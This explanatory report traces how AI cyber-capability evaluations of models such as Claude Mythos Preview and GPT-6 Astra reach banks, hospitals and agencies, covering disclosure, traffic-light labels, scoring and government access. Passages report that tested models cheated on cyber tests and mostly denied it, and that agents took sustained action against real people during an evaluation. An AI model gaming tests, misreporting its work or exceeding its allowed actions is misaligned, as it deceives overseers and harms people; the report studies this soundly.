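# How Capability Evaluation Findings Reach the People Who Must Act on Them

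## The people and documents between a test and an operator

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. In cybersecurity, evaluators test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them, or break into a simulated computer network and work through it to a target. Model developers run many of these tests, and government institutes and independent groups run others. Operators are the banks, power companies, hospitals and other organisations that run the systems an attacker would go after. They have no part in the testing, but the results matter a great deal to them.

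Many operators learn of a test result second- or third-hand. National cyber agencies, which warn and help organisations under attack, publish advisories that describe a threat and recommend actions. Sector regulators, such as bank supervisors, write to the firms they oversee. Firms in the same industry exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Each of these bodies needs time to write its notice, and each may drop a caveat or make the result sound more alarming.

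### The announcement of 7 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. It also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US government officials.

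### Capability findings and flaw reports

A capability finding states that a model can do something. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No software company can issue a patch for that. The result matters to any organisation with a poorly defended network, but it doesn't identify which machine to fix. The Institute therefore gave general advice, which was to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

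A flaw report states that a particular piece of software has a particular weakness. A good example is the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), published on 26 March. It describes a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-4747, in the free operating system FreeBSD. The code that checks data packets arriving at a file server copied part of each packet into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. An attacker could send too much data, overwrite adjacent memory and run commands in the core of the operating system. Administrators with no FreeBSD machines could see from the line headed "Affects" that the report did not concern them. All supported versions had the flaw, but machines that had not loaded the affected module were safe. The FreeBSD Project had no workaround, but it listed the corrected versions and the commands for installing them,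 including the reboot.

Even this short notice contradicts itself. According to its problem description, the attacker can get in without logging on, but its impact statement attributes the attack to an "authenticated user." In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who wrote the fix, described the attacker as unauthenticated, which is the more dangerous case.

The FreeBSD Project credited the discovery to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic "using Claude". Twelve days later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had, on its own, written an attack that took full control of a machine through FreeBSD's file server. Administrators therefore had the patch before the public had heard of the model, and they could not have guessed from the patch notice what the model could do.

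Flaw reports and capability findings need to go to different people and need different kinds of secrecy. An attacker can use a flaw report until a patch exists, so the finder tells the software's maintainers privately first and everyone else later. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws they had found because maintainers had not yet patched them. This kind of secrecy usually has a time limit. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws the company reports in 2026, and targets of 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, for those it reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI leaves its timelines open-ended by default.

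With a capability finding, no maintainer can fix the problem, and far more organisations have reason to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for handling such findings in the United States, nonetheless argues for telling defenders privately before the public. It reasons that defenders have time to respond as long as attackers either do not know the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. A careless social media post can alert attackers, and they can gain access if someone steals the model or another developer catches up. The case for privacy is persuasive for a handful of recipients, such as a cyber agency and some large software makers, but not for every hospital in a country, because nobody can brief that many people and expect them all to keep the secret.

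The word "vulnerabilities" can mislead here. Under an agreement of March 2025, the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share "capabilities of concern" separately from "vulnerabilities". The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "vulnerabilities" to mean weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the hole in FreeBSD would not count as one.

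### What each body can do that the others cannot

The developer sees the model first and decides who else may use it. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release on 7 April, which no cyber agency or bank could have done. The developer also knows about flaws that it cannot yet publish, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of documents they were withholding, so that readers could later confirm that the documents had existed at the time.

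An outside evaluator can run the same test on models from competing developers. The AI Security Institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that compares only its own earlier and later models cannot tell whether its rivals are close behind, which anyone estimating how long a warning will stay useful needs to know.

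National cyber agencies see real attacks on many victims at once, so they can establish how attacks are changing, which a test on a simulated network cannot. In its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported numerous incidents in which attackers had used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA observed that the attacks had grown in speed and scale, but that the tools had not changed the attackers' techniques or the flaws they targeted.

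A sector regulator has legal power over the firms it supervises, so a bank has to take its letters seriously. Australia's prudential regulator wrote to the financial sector about Mythos-class models in the last week of April, according to CSO Online's *Bank regulator sounds warning over cybersecurity threat posed by AI models* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services followed with two letters on 21 May. The department asked firms to be ready but added no new obligations, according to *NY DFS Issues Guidance on Preparation for Heightened Cybersecurity Threats*, by the security company Jetstream Security.

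An ISAC can share one firm's experience with its competitors. On 19 April, FS-ISAC, the centre for financial services, issued general advice in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). It urged firms to clear their backlog of known flaws, replace software that its makers no longer support, and cut the time allowed for repairs from weeks to days. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* later added lessons from member institutions that had access to the most advanced models, so that banks without access could learn from them.

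Only the operator can install the patch, and this is often the slow step. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, explains that publishing a patch can let attackers start exploiting the flaw while operators are still working out which of their machines have it. Hospitals and utilities often cannot take systems offline to install an update. The paper cites a survey of 150 respondents on the systems that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power grids. Only 15% of the organisations patched those systems at least monthly. Among the main obstacles, 48% of respondents named a lack of staff or expertise and 47% the fear of downtime.

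*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes adding a coordinator, preferably inside government, to collect capability findings, sort them and pass the serious ones to whichever agency should respond. No US government body was doing this in 2024. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was still warning that information can fail to reach the people who most need it when nobody is "clearly designated to receive or act on" it.

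### Who may see a notice: the Traffic Light Protocol

Organizations that exchange security warnings mark them with Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels, which limit how far recipients may share them. The current version, 2.0, is in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else; in a meeting, the information stays with those present |
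| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the same organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the same organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get the source's permission. The system depends on trust. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) states that the labels are not legally binding and do not override legal obligations.

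AMBER causes the most trouble because it lets information flow down to clients but not up to suppliers. A cyber agency that receives an AMBER notice may pass it to the organisations it serves, and should relabel it AMBER+STRICT so that it goes no further. The management of an ISAC may send its members an AMBER notice addressed to the centre, but an ordinary member may not forward one to the other members. A hospital that pays an outside company to run its security may not show that company an AMBER notice without the source's permission. CISA's reason is that the company could pass the notice to all its other clients, which would make AMBER the same as GREEN. This is reasonable, but operators who rely on contractors for their security must get the source's permission before anyone can act, unless the source already granted it in the notice.

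General preparation advice needs none of this because it contains no directions for an attack. FS-ISAC marked its April advisory "TLP WHITE", which meant anyone could read it. TLP version 2.0 had renamed that label CLEAR in 2022.

### Counting the delay

The time between a test and a safer operator has three parts. The first, d1, runs from the test to the first disclosure of its result. Then d2 runs from that disclosure to advice that an operator can use, and d3 from the advice to completed action. The total delay D is their sum:

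D = d1 + d2 + d3

The warning time, W, starts when d1 starts and ends when attackers have a comparable capability. A warning gets an operator ready in time only if D is shorter than W.

For a flaw report, d2 can be close to zero. The FreeBSD Project sent out its notice, which included commands, about three hours after it began correcting the supported versions. For a capability finding, somebody first has to work out what a bank should do about a 32-step attack on a simulated network. FS-ISAC published its answer twelve days after the Mythos announcement.

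The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's test shows that a model can attack networks on its own. The developer discloses the result after 30 days, and the national cyber agency needs 20 more to publish usable advice. A bank takes 60 days to carry out the advice, and a hospital takes 200. Attackers get a comparable model 180 days after the test.

| Invented figures, in days | Bank | Hospital |
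|---|---|---|
| d1, test to first disclosure | 30 | 30 |
| d2, disclosure to usable advice | 20 | 20 |
| d3, advice to completed action | 60 | 200 |
| D, total delay | 110 | 250 |
| W, warning time | 180 | 180 |
| Result | 70 days to spare | 70 days late |

Suppose the developer had disclosed the result on the day of the test and the agency had published its advice that same afternoon. The hospital would still have needed 200 days and missed by 20. Faster warnings alone cannot rescue an operator whose d3 is longer than W. It has to act faster, or something has to hold the attackers back for longer. (Finishing late still beats not finishing: this hospital is exposed for 70 days, where one that ignored the advice stays exposed.)

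These quantities are harder to measure in real cases than the table suggests. A private disclosure gives the organisations that receive it a shorter d1 than everyone else. Some of Anthropic's partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. For a flaw report, the end of d3 is clear because an administrator can check whether a machine has the patch, but the wait can begin well before the operator has a patch to install. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629. A capability finding has no equivalent check, because advice like "patch faster" has no completion date. Anyone measuring d3 therefore has to choose a milestone, such as the day a bank clears its backlog of known flaws.

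W is the least certain of all, because nobody knows it when the warning goes out. In the cyber scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a hostile state builds a comparable model a year after the defenders' response. By then the defenders have used the original model to find and patch the major flaws, so the state's attacks achieve little. FS-ISAC told its members in April 2026 only that they had an "unknown window". IAPS estimated that adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, assuming that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. The estimate also assumes that adversaries have to build their own model. If they stole Mythos Preview, W could be far shorter.

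## What evaluations and system cards say, and what they leave out

Cyber evaluators mainly use two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. In a cyber range, the model must complete dozens of linked steps to take over a simulated network of many machines, as a real intruder would.

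The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and a cyber range, and published its results the week after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

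Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. This failure shouldn't reassure a power company, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, and AISI therefore learned little about how it would handle the control equipment.

AISI qualified the successes just as carefully. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and it began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Staff monitoring a hospital's network, for example, might catch the intruder at step 5.

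### Budget, attempts and scoring

Evaluators have to decide how much computing each attempt may use. They measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and 50 million on the harder CTF challenges. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges as it approached the limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

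Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and some of the older models in the comparison had only five attempts at the full budget. CTF scores vary too. gentic.news, reporting on AISI's later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives Mythos Preview's expert score as 68.6% rather than 73%, against 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

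Scoring rules can matter more than either. AISI counts how many attempts succeed. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own, and it passes a model on a range if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success each time. Its chance of passing OpenAI's test is

1 − 0.7^16 ≈ 0.997

The same model would score 30% by one method and almost 100% by the other. Both methods are defensible, because the higher score fits an attacker who can retry without consequence until one attempt works, while the lower score fits an attacker whom defenders will throw out after the first noisy failure. But a bank's security team that compares the two percentages without reading the scoring rules will reach a badly wrong conclusion.

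A model may also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated in its cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). An evaluator who checks only whether the model produced the flag will count a shortcut as hacking skill.

### The May retest

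AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI published these results on 13 May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

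The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. But Epoch AI also compared results from other benchmarks and likewise judged the newer version much stronger.

Anthropic had given the newer version to its partners on 7 April, according to Epoch AI, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also describes it as the version partners received. In its April post, AISI did not say which version it had tested. For about a month, then, the British government's published range results described a weaker model than the one dozens of companies were already using.

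AISI used the May post to revise its estimate of how fast models are improving. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own by the time a human expert would need. The longest tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of the time take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from a factor of 2.8 a year to 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they had started a new one.

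The tasks had become too easy to settle the question. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. To compare models over time, it also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, but this cap understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

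### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building one with the security company SpecterOps. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no route to the target planted by its designers for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

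| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that finished the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, partners' version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, partners' version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
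| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true success rate above roughly 73%, so small samples are no longer much of an objection.

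Other objections remain. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so a member of the public using the same model would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had said in April it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but Zero Energy, though a better-built network, is still unguarded.

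Irregular, another outside evaluator, was less impressed by how GPT-6 Astra handled strong defences. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on separate challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular considered the model a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

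OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability depends on the word "hardened". A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. Irregular's finding doesn't necessarily contradict that, because the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". An operator can't learn from either evaluator whether its own network would count as hardened.

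### From test to publication

The delay between a test and its first disclosure (d1 in the previous section) varies a good deal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results 18 days after finishing, when OpenAI had already launched the model. AISI took longer to disclose its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, which it made internally in February and published in the May post.

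Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. If the cyber tests began around then, d1 was about six weeks. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. In August it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level, and in September it published its full safety overview. Such early notice is less precise but gives defenders extra weeks.

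Evaluators sometimes have to pause their tests. In August AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests to tighten internet access and add live monitoring. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. The pause was sensible, but for several weeks the British government produced less of the evidence its cyber agency depends on.

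### Inside two system cards

The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long, with seven pages on cybersecurity and 39 on the model's own welfare. Anthropic put much of the technical detail on cybersecurity in the separate post by Carlini and colleagues. The card's cyber section covers three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and some outside testing. One benchmark, Cybench, is a set of 35 CTF challenges. The model solved all of them in every trial, so the score can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

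The most revealing test used known flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. *Firefox 147*, a set of reading notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview achieved at least partial success in 84% of attempts, against 15.2% for Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, from the same notes, records that it succeeded fully, by running its own code, in 72.4% of attempts. Anthropic then removed the two bugs the model had exploited most often and ran the test again. The rate of partial or full success barely changed, at 85.2%, but full code execution fell to 4.4%.

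Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second result, because it changes the meaning of the first. Two bugs accounted for nearly all the complete successes. This suggests that attackers using this model would do most of their damage through a few especially exploitable flaws, and that fixing those quickly would help a lot. Someone who reads only "72.4%" will instead imagine a model that can turn almost any browser flaw into a working attack.

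Anthropic's formal risk conclusions in the card do not cover cyberattacks. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic assessed four dangers. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one involves models that act against their developers' intentions, and one involves the automation of research. Anthropic rated catastrophic risk as low overall. It also withheld the model from general release, largely because of the model's cyber abilities, though a footnote explains that the policy did not require this. A hospital manager who read in the summary that "catastrophic risks remain low" could easily miss that this conclusion does not cover cyberattacks.

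OpenAI's policy does include cyberattacks, with "High" and "Critical" levels. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra emphasizes safeguards. OpenAI monitors the model's full activity, including its written reasoning, and makes the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. These measures affect how easily an attacker can use the model, which a test with safeguards off cannot measure. In another set of tests by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though an attacker can keep rewording a refused request.

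GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores show how quickly a test can stop being useful. In June, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench among the benchmarks hard enough to separate the leading models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones during training. Either way, 39% is the better guide for an operator estimating how soon attackers could exploit a flaw that became public last week.

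### What a hospital's security officer could use

After reading all of this, a security officer at a mid-sized hospital going into a budget meeting would want to know which of her systems are exposed, how skilled an attacker would have to be, what an attack would cost, and how long she has to prepare.

She learns very little about exposure. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which nearly every computer in the building runs. AISI's description is more useful because she can compare her own network with the kind it describes, which is small, weakly defended and already open to an intruder. But The Last Ones simulates a company and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial plant, so she will have to guess how the results apply to scanners and infusion pumps.

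Evidence on how much skill attackers need is also limited. AISI's staff gave the models a goal and network access, and the models did the rest. That suggests an attacker needs less expertise than before, but the staff who set up the test are experts. A better method is an uplift trial, which compares how people perform with and without the model's help. Anthropic's card describes two such trials for biology but lists none in its cyber section.

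The newest results help her most on cost. In April, AISI gave the budget in tokens, which a hospital board would not understand. By December it was giving dollars and hours. At $168 a success, no hospital is too small to be worth attacking, and 15.4 hours fits within a weekend when nobody is watching the network. These figures cover only computing. An attacker must also get into the network and obtain a model without safeguards, and either could cost far more. The most famous model is also not always the cheapest. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

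How long she has depends on when attackers get a comparable model. That can't be worked out from AISI's doubling times, which track the best models and not how far behind the others are. Comparing developers gives a better clue. By 13 May, GPT-5.5 had matched the 3 in 10 that AISI reported for Mythos Preview in April, so a second company reached that level within about a month. The British and American government institutes have also jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compares it with other models on ExploitBench and includes margins of error. Regular comparisons like this would help her plan more than another record score from the leading model would.

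She can still tell the meeting that network monitoring, with somebody on call at weekends, looks worth paying for. Nobody was monitoring the ranges that the models beat, and evasion was GPT-6 Astra's lowest score among those Irregular highlighted.

### What redaction can change

Some omissions are deliberate, and outsiders can rarely tell how much they matter. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and has read unpublished material at Anthropic. Its reviews cover misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and the automation of AI research. They don't cover cyberattacks, but judging an incomplete document poses the same problem there.

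Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of its safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples did not reverse the conclusion that the risk was low, but they gave a good reason to trust it less as models improve, which readers of the public version could not see.

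The review had limits. METR's reviewers called it relatively lightweight, and it relied on that one report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The review was published on 20 October, more than two months after the risk report, so anyone who had to make a decision in September had only Anthropic's account.

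METR got much more access for a second project but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement outsiders cannot check.

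Readers do at least know that something is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. It publishes a redaction statement with each review, and these statements can also be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

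Cyber evaluations could include the same kind of statement. An independent reader who had seen the withheld results could tell a hospital whether those results would change the advice, and this would give attackers very little useful information. Publishing the code of an undisclosed attack would be dangerous, and the hospital has no use for it.

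## Who is told before the public

Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it. CISA, the agency that warns American hospitals and power companies about cyberattacks, got the model about two months after the announcement. At first Anthropic chose who got early access, but over the rest of 2026 the US government became more involved in that decision, mostly in private.

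### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Its launch partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and one bank, JPMorganChase. All eleven are American, and all except JPMorganChase mainly supply technology that other organisations run.

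Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) explains the selection more fully. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. It looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

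This is a sensible way to find flaws, because one fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update. It also excludes nearly every organisation that only uses software. A regional hospital can't affect 100 million people, so it depends on its suppliers being members and sending it patches. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It added more from these sectors in June, 56 days after the announcement, but many of the new members were again software suppliers.

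Members could use the model to search their own code, examine finished programs without the source code and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, a 100-million-token attempt, the size AISI allowed on its ranges, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. That expense would matter much more to a small water company than to JPMorganChase.

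Members also agreed to share what lessons they could with one another, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Everyone else had weaker options. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate programme, and other organisations could scan their code with Anthropic's public models. In June, about 200 organisations were in the programme, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

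OpenAI later planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security teams that apply and qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Small firms have a better chance of getting access through applications than through invitations, but they still need a security team to apply.

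Most foreign governments were left out too. In April, Anthropic offered to work with local, state and federal officials in the United States and named no other government. Britain was an exception, since AISI tested the model and published its results the following week. Glasswing membership did not guarantee access either. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, the successor model, only to vetted Glasswing members. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* recounts how the US government used export controls to effectively ban Mythos 5 over a single weekend in mid-June.

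### CISA's 64-day wait

CISA was the strangest absence from the April list. Axios' *Scoop*, a news report from that month, said the agency did not have Mythos Preview, although two other parts of the government did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had the model even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department also had it, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it.

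An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what Mythos Preview could do. This is compatible with the missing access, because an agency can be briefed without being given the model. A briefed agency knows what the developer has chosen to tell it, but it needs the model to run its own tests on the software that its hospitals and utilities use.

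| Who | When they had Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | From 24 February (an early version) |
| Some Glasswing partners | Several weeks before 7 April |
| NSA and CAISI | By the time of Axios' April report |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June, once each met the security requirements |
| CISA | Around 10 June |

Nobody has publicly explained the delay. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment to Axios, which could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had played a part. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. One industry source complained that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat information with. If so, the cuts had hurt communication in both directions, since CISA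 also relies on companies to tell it about attacks.

Other federal agencies were confused as well. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reports that many of their technology chiefs complained privately that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had not briefed them properly. Some wanted to know how to use the model to scan their networks, and others wanted to know why they didn't have it. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) adds that these officials were asking companies what Mythos Preview could do. Government agencies normally expect to be the ones warning companies about new threats.

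CISA got full access around 10 June, about 64 days after the announcement. An official told Defense One that the White House cyber office still had not set clear terms for using it by then.

None of the reporting connects the nine-week delay to a successful attack. Without the model, CISA could still tell operators to patch faster and watch their networks, and CAISI could have passed on its own test results. Some experts had doubts about CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. But during the delay, when operators most wanted to know how seriously to take Anthropic's claims, CISA couldn't check them for itself. It also couldn't use the model to search for flaws in the specialised software that water companies and small utilities use, which few of Glasswing's first members had any reason to examine.

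### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI had a head start because it already had agreements with developers. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

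The agreements let government staff test a model before and after its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can test in classified facilities.

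NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, described what developers and the government would gain from this but did not mention telling operators anything. So although CAISI is well placed to make a capability finding early, an operator such as a bank has no assurance that it will ever hear about it. NIST later took down its announcement without explanation, CIO Dive reported.

### Executive Order 14409

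The administration initially opposed this sort of oversight. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that developers give the government their safety test results. Mythos Preview changed the White House's position, according to CIO Dive, but not completely. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Technology executives and some of his advisers thought this was too long, and he refused to sign, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to innovation. On 2 June, he signed a version that shortened this period to 30 days.

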